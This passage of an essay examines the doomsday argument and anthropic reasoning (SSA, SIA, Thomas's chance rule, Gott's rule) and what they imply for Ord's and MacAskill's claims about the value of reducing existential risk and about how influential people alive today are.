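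Suppose the odds of a single burst were 9 to 1 in favor, and the factor is 1,000. Our birth rank is 1,000 times less probable if the burst happens, so the odds fall to 9 to 1,000 and the probability falls from 90% to about 0.9%. A decision about colonies therefore appears to have made an event in deep space much less likely.

Bostrom replies that the plan would be a sign that no burst was coming, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but would not prevent one. He also thinks we have excellent grounds for believing that nobody will carry out such a plan, and that if somebody had, the bursts would have come anyway. Even so, some decision theories take into account what an act is a sign of as well as what it causes, and under those theories UN++ should adopt the plan if the bursts were bad enough.

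His second case involves physical chance. Joe, the only observer so far, has built a quantum device that outputs a random digit. Unless the digit is zero, another machine will make ten thousand clones of him. The chance of a zero is one in ten, but under SSA Joe should be 99.9% confident of a zero before he runs the device. Bostrom himself calls this deeply counterintuitive. Philosophers usually accept some version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, that you should match your confidence to the known chance unless you have inadmissible information, such as a glimpse of the result. Bostrom classes Joe's knowledge of his place in history as inadmissible. This makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but knowing that you came first does not seem much like a glimpse of the result.

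Schwarz's 2024 blog post *Reasoning about doom* criticises the usual form of the doomsday argument before offering a third case. He objects that the usual form considers only two population sizes. If we instead start by treating every total from 1 to 10^100 as equally likely, a total of exactly 100 billion ends up no more probable than a total within about 500 of 100 trillion. But that starting point gives almost no weight to an early end, which Ord puts at about one in six. Schwarz also objects that we know much more than our birth rank, for instance that the population has been growing, which favours futures with many more people.

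His own case avoids both complications. In it, we have built a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure its survival across the planets for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has been able to measure that digit. A 50% chance of each outcome seems reasonable, yet SSA and our early birth rank make it almost certain that the digit is even and the device will destroy us.

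All three results depend on counting the additional people, whether colonists, clones or distant descendants, as members of our class. If we leave them out, the probability stays at 90% for the burst, 10% for the zero and 50% for the even digit. Each case therefore counts only against SSA with an inclusive class. Bostrom's scheme also gives a reason to leave these people out, since they would know how things had turned out and we do not.

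That reason is no longer sufficient if we change Joe's case slightly, so that the clones wake with no memories and no clue that they are clones. They are then uncertain about the digit too, and if they share Joe's class, he should again expect a zero. He can avoid this only by also excluding people who do not know their place in history. Such exclusions bring the class closer to the minimum that Bostrom rules out. This lends some support to Carlsmith's charge, though there may still be an acceptable class between that minimum and one broad enough to include the clones.

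The repairs do not help the doomsday argument. The later people in that argument are related to us as the clones are to Joe, so a reference class that lets Joe trust the physics of his device also lets us trust ordinary estimates of risk. Anyone who keeps the argument should be prepared to accept the strange results too, as Leslie is.

### Doing without random sampling

Some critics give up the sampling assumption. The statistician Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning, which ignores which observer you are. You take into account everything else you know, including all your memories, and this amounts to learning that someone with exactly those memories exists. The short and long histories can be the same for everyone born so far, so such a person is equally likely to exist in either, and the prior stays at 1/6. The method stops working if the universe is large enough to contain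 every possible set of memories, because every theory then makes that person's existence certain. Bostrom's minimal class fails for the same reason.

*The Noonday Argument* objects that reasoning as a random observer leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. If you are the only observer, a randomly chosen observer is certain to be you. If there are eight billion, the chance is one in eight billion, so this reasoning multiplies the odds of solipsism relative to that larger world by eight billion. The paper instead compares physical theories through detailed third-person descriptions of what happens and who observes it. Facts about your own position don't count directly for or against a theory, but only affect how much weight you give to different provisional assessments of it. On this approach, the doomsday argument fails when we apply it to ourselves but can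 work for an outsider. An alien who picked a human at random and got the 117 billionth ever born would have evidence for a short human history, because the alien could have picked anyone.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from the Principal Principle. He argues that known chances should fix your confidence once your evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it fits at most one person at one time in each possible world. Knowing your birth rank achieves this, at least if everyone has the same lifespan. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that only 100 billion people will ever live and a 1/2 chance that 100 quadrillion will. On learning that you are the 70 billionth, you should give each outcome a probability of 1/2. Thomas also derives a general rule for the probability that you have property F, given that you have property G:

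probability = expected number of people with both F and G ÷ expected number with G.

If 1/6 is the objective chance of the short history in the worked example, the rule leaves that probability unchanged. Exactly one person has our birth rank in either history, so the expected number of people with our rank is 1/6 in the short history and 1 overall, and dividing the first by the second gives 1/6. Someone who knew only that they were human would instead divide the 33 billion people expected in the short history by the 167 trillion expected overall, and would give the short history a probability of just 0.02%. SIA produces the same figure as an intermediate step. Thomas doesn't mind this, because a person with no idea of their place in the world would be in a very strange position, and we shouldn't be surprised if their beliefs were strange too.

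Thomas's rule needs no reference class, and it does not treat your existence as evidence. But it favours worlds containing many duplicates of you. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people would be a million widely separated copies of the first 100 billion. You could not tell from ordinary evidence which copy you were, and under his rule you should be extremely confident that the larger population was real. Thomas thinks he has to accept this, though he finds it the least satisfying part of his theory.

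Ord's one in six is a considered estimate, not the known chance of a physical event, so the rule doesn't strictly cover it. Thomas suggests extending the rule to such estimates, because people usually judge how likely something is while taking for granted who and when they are, and their judgement already allows for this. Ord assessed the dangers of this century knowing that he lived in it, so on this reading his birth rank gives no further reason to revise his estimate. Reviving the doomsday argument would require a separate estimate of how probable an early end would seem to somebody who didn't know when they lived.

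## What the argument does to the value of reducing risk

If both replies fail, and we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, then in the worked example the short history of 200 billion births is 99.5% likely and the long history of 200 trillion births is about 0.5% likely. This might be a reason to work harder to prevent extinction, or a reason to stop counting on the distant future.

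### What a cut of one percentage point is worth

The figures here are illustrative and based on that example. The two histories differ by almost 200 trillion births, so moving one percentage point of final probability from the short history to the long one adds about 2 trillion lives in expectation. The gain is the same whether the probability of the short history falls from 99% to 98% or from 17% to 16%. On this reading, the doomsday argument makes no difference to the value of a one-point reduction in risk.

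People who estimate the effect of a real intervention usually mean a cut in the prior risk, not a cut of this kind. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord guessed that removing the threat of war between great powers would lower this century's existential risk by about a tenth, or "something like a percentage point" of the total. He was thinking about weapons and international cooperation, not birth ranks, so that percentage point comes off the prior, and a believer in SSA still has to update on birth rank afterwards.

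The prior probability of the short history then falls from 16.7% to 15.7%, but its posterior probability falls only from 99.50% to 99.46%. The gain is about 76 billion lives. If the long history were 100 times larger, the gain would rise only to about 77 billion, but on the first reading it would grow from 2 trillion to 200 trillion.

Even the smaller gain, 76 billion lives, is about 950 times the gain among people now alive. There are about 8 billion of them, so lowering the chance of a sudden extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million in expectation. The comparison is slightly unfair because the short history lasts for another 550 years or so, but if it ended today the gain would still be about 45 billion. After the update, the gain in future lives is still hundreds of times the gain in present lives, down from 25,000 times.

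### Whether your own choice counts as evidence

The figure of 76 billion comes from counting the decision to act as evidence about the future, much as UN++'s plan for space colonies was counted as evidence about gamma-ray bursts. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell notes that the value of averting a danger depends on what the future would be like given that we averted it. He asks whether our estimate of that future should count our own choice as evidence, as evidential decision theory recommends, or leave it out, as causal decision theory does. He was not discussing the doomsday argument, but the answer matters a great deal to it.

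Reducing a one-in-six risk by one percentage point prevents about 6% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. A causal decision theorist who is 99.5% sure that disaster is coming, and who doesn't expect anyone to fund the programme, should therefore think that funding it would have about a 6% chance of preventing the disaster. That chance is worth 12 trillion lives, six times the programme's value without the doomsday argument. But if they become sure that the programme will go ahead, its value falls to about 13 billion lives, because a world that the programme saves contains 200 trillion people, and SSA makes our early rank very improbable in such a world. The doomsday argument can therefore make risk reduction look more urgent or much less urgent, depending on one's decision theory and on what one expects to happen.

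The doomsday argument's force might also depend on the kind of danger. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that in an infinite universe the argument applies only to causes that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. Our birth rank would then be no evidence about a danger specific to humanity.

Another approach, in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), is to ask what people should choose instead of what they should believe. On this account, people behave as SSA would lead us to expect if they are selfish, or if they are average utilitarians, who care about average rather than total welfare. Suppose two coupons pay the same amount, one if X happens and the other if Y happens. Each event has a probability of one half, and humanity survives only if X happens. An average utilitarian divides the payment by the number of people who ever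 live, so it counts for less in a more populous world. With the populations of the worked example, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much as the coupon on X. An average utilitarian therefore chooses as if X were improbable, while still believing that X and Y are equally probable.

A later forum post, *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, concludes that the effect comes from the person's preferences, not from the probability of doom. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, should act on the ordinary estimate of risk. If this is right, the doomsday argument has the least force against the people most persuaded by Ord's appeal to trillions of future lives. However, this conclusion requires giving up the idea that such cases have a correct probability, which many people who accept SSA would refuse to do.

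### Why a high risk does not strengthen the case

Ord's pessimism about the present century causes a difficulty even without the doomsday argument. The philosopher David Thorstad studied a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In it, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, this equals the value of only four centuries.

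If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, so the gain is fv. This gain doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives us more to remove but makes the future less valuable. Thorstad (2022) observes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century. If we instead reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, d, the gain is dv/r, which is smaller the higher we think the risk is.

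In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he tries several ways to rescue the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value. Letting the value of successive centuries grow linearly doesn't help much, since a 10% cut in a 20% risk would still be worth only half as much as the present century. He thinks the best hope is a time of perils. The table gives the value, in centuries, of the same 10% cut when the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and then drops.

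| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. He thinks Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids but do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which Ord considers far more dangerous. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to bring the risk down, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perilous period. In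 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he describes these arguments for it as inconclusive.

The doomsday argument challenges the same part of Ord's case. The large values in the table come from a long, safe period afterwards, and if that period is populous, our early birth rank is strong evidence against it under SSA. SSA also makes the value of reducing risk fall more steeply as the prior risk rises. Lowering the prior probability of the short history by one percentage point would add about 8.7 trillion lives if that probability started at 2%, but only about 76 billion if it started at one in six.

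### If you are only partly convinced

Few people should be certain of SSA. Suppose you are 90% confident that the doomsday update is correct and 10% confident that you should keep your prior, either because SIA cancels the update or because we are not a random sample. Lowering the prior risk by one percentage point is worth 76 billion lives on the first view and 2 trillion on the second. The weighted average is about 268 billion lives, and three-quarters of that comes from the second view, even though you give it only a 10% chance of being right.

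The size of the long history then matters again. If it were 100 times larger, the second view would supply more than 99% of the expected value, and even a 1% credence in that view would be enough for it to supply most of the value. If the second view is SIA, the late Great Filter might lower these figures but would not cap them.

Critics call this sort of reasoning fanatical because it lets small probabilities of enormous benefits decide what we do. That criticism is fair if someone is 99.9% sure of SSA and still acts for the sake of quadrillions of future people. It is much weaker against someone who thinks there is at least a 10% chance that we should reject the update, since we take one-in-ten chances seriously in ordinary life. A credence of at least 10% seems reasonable, given how many philosophers reject the doomsday argument and how little they agree about why.

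### The argument from importance

We may be unusual in our importance as well as our birth rank. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen bases a second doomsday argument on this importance, which he measures by the largest expected difference that any action open to us would make to the total value of history. People can be important in this sense even if they never take that action. If we live in a time of perils, we are extraordinarily important, because we can still affect whether humanity survives, and people in a safer future could do nothing comparable.

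Mogensen supposes that 100 billion humans will ever live if we fail to get through this period and 100 trillion if we succeed, and that 10 billion of them are as important as we are in either case. A random human then has a one in ten chance of being that important if we fail, and a one in 10,000 chance if we succeed. Our importance is therefore 1,000 times as likely if we fail, which raises a 5% prior probability of early extinction to about 98%. Harris notes in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that doubling the smaller total to 200 billion would only lower the result to about 96%.

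Mogensen thinks SIA cannot cancel this shift. He argues that the boost from SIA already offsets the evidence "I am here now." That evidence entails that we are early but not that we are important, so our importance, unlike our birth rank, is further evidence. Using SIA to offset it as well would count the boost twice.

This step looks doubtful on his own figures. The first 100 billion people exist in both cases, and 10 billion of them are important whether or not anyone comes later. Someone who already knows they are among the first 100 billion therefore has a one in ten chance of being important in either case, so learning that they are important shouldn't shift the odds between the two cases. If that's right, a supporter of SIA can reject both doomsday arguments, and a supporter of SSA cannot multiply the two factors of 1,000 together.

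Mogensen himself tries to avoid the conclusion differently, by asking whether we might be less unusual than we seem. If the risk stayed at 15% per century, humanity would probably still be extinct within 450 years. If it fell and then rose again when the stars burn out, the people facing it would have far fewer future lives to protect, so we would still be unusually important. He leans towards the view that we have almost no influence over whether humanity survives, in which case our importance would be ordinary and would give no reason to expect extinction.

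This escape threatens Ord's conclusion more directly than the original doomsday argument does. Ord wants people to reduce existential risk, but there is no point in trying if they can't. The original argument, which is based on birth rank, doesn't affect the reasons that concern people alive today, whereas powerlessness would undermine those too. Mogensen says he is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would still be a high priority. Our view of our own influence would have to change drastically, since even a tiny influence over a vast future would make us very important.

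### MacAskill and Ord on how influential we are

The philosopher William MacAskill also uses random sampling to question our influence, but he doesn't predict doom. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) considers the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending resources directly rather than investing them. He accepts SIA and agrees that it neutralises the doomsday argument, but he separately uses SSA to set the prior probability that we are this influential. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in 100 million.

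To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 has a Bayes factor of about 3, and the arguments for a time of perils are much less formal than a trial. MacAskill thinks it more likely that we have misjudged our influence. He concludes that altruists should generally invest their resources for later use, since money growing at 5% a year would increase 17,000-fold in two centuries. His objection is to Ord's sense of urgency, not to his concern for the distant future.

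Ord had already criticised an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. In the comments, he argued that the prior probability of a pivotal event should decline over time, because an existential catastrophe, or an event that permanently locks in one set of values, would prevent similar events later. He modelled this with Laplace's law of succession. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and you initially treat all values of that chance as equally likely. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2).

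Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a prior probability of about 1 in 2,000 for a pivotal event this century. Ord's preferred prior, which gives more weight to chances near zero and one, halves that figure. But he thinks we should measure time in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history. The prior probability then becomes 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred version, and he thinks the available evidence could easily raise it above 10%.

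MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord's figure is the probability that an event happens this century, but it might be one that nobody alive can influence. MacAskill also argued that Laplace's rule fails for claims like his own. The rule would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that human knew that billions more were coming. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule makes their chances of being the most influential add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one. The rule's answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. In the 2020 paper he calls Ord's proposal "a red herring". He agrees that there are reasons to expect early people to have more influence, but says these should be treated as evidence, not built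 into the prior.

Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to every superlative, only where the total population is very uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. His formula mainly illustrated the weaker point that the prior should decline. He also thought that MacAskill's method proved too much, since it implied almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in during the next century. He compared this to the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. The prior in MacAskill's example was low because of an assumption about how long humanity would last.

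Mogensen (2022) makes a similar objection in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill's claim includes a vast future population, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to hurry. Mogensen suggests that the claim should be about the expected population instead. Under SSA, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is then E[1/N] rather than 1/E[N], where N is the number of people still to come, in millions. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, E[1/N] is at least 1 in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than the one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets for a future of a trillion trillion people.

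This correction makes our influence credible by using the average of 1/N, which also set the ceiling in the worked example. Here too, nearly all of that average comes from histories that end early, so a believer in SSA who then takes our influence as given is led back to expecting an early end.

MacAskill can avoid this because he accepts SIA. If we first weight each history by its population, the prior is 1/E[N], which is as tiny as he thought. But that is the prior for someone who has no idea when they live. MacAskill says that living while civilisation is still small and confined to one planet should cause "a major update" in favour of our being highly influential. The dispute is then mostly about how strong that evidence is, which we cannot determine from sampling.

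### Gott's rule

Ord remarked in passing that Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument leads to the same kind of prior as his own. Gott's method doesn't involve listing possible histories. It treats our birth rank as a random point in the sequence of all human births, so the fraction of births that have already happened is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The total will exceed Z times the births so far only if that fraction is below 1/Z, which has probability 1/Z. The total therefore has an even chance of being less than double the present 117 billion, and about one chance in 1,700 of reaching 200 trillion.

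Without an upper limit, the expected total number of births is infinite, because the chance of exceeding a given multiple of the births so far falls only in proportion to that multiple. If we cap the total at M times the births so far, the expected total is 1 + ln M times the births so far, where ln is the natural logarithm. A cap of a million times gives an expected total of about 15 times the births so far, or 1.7 trillion people, and a cap of a billion times gives about 22 times. The expected total therefore has no fixed ceiling, as it did with Ord's one in six, but even enormous increases in the cap add relatively little to it.

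Ord used his prior for the timing of pivotal events, some of which humanity could survive and flourish after. He meant it as a starting point before considering evidence about particular dangers, not as a forecast of how many people will live. Applied to extinction alone, the same prior makes the risk fall as more people are born, but slowly. At 150 million births a year, the risk would take about 100,000 years to fall to 0.1% per century. Any reason to expect the steep drop that Ord hopes for within a few centuries would have to come from the evidence about particular dangers.
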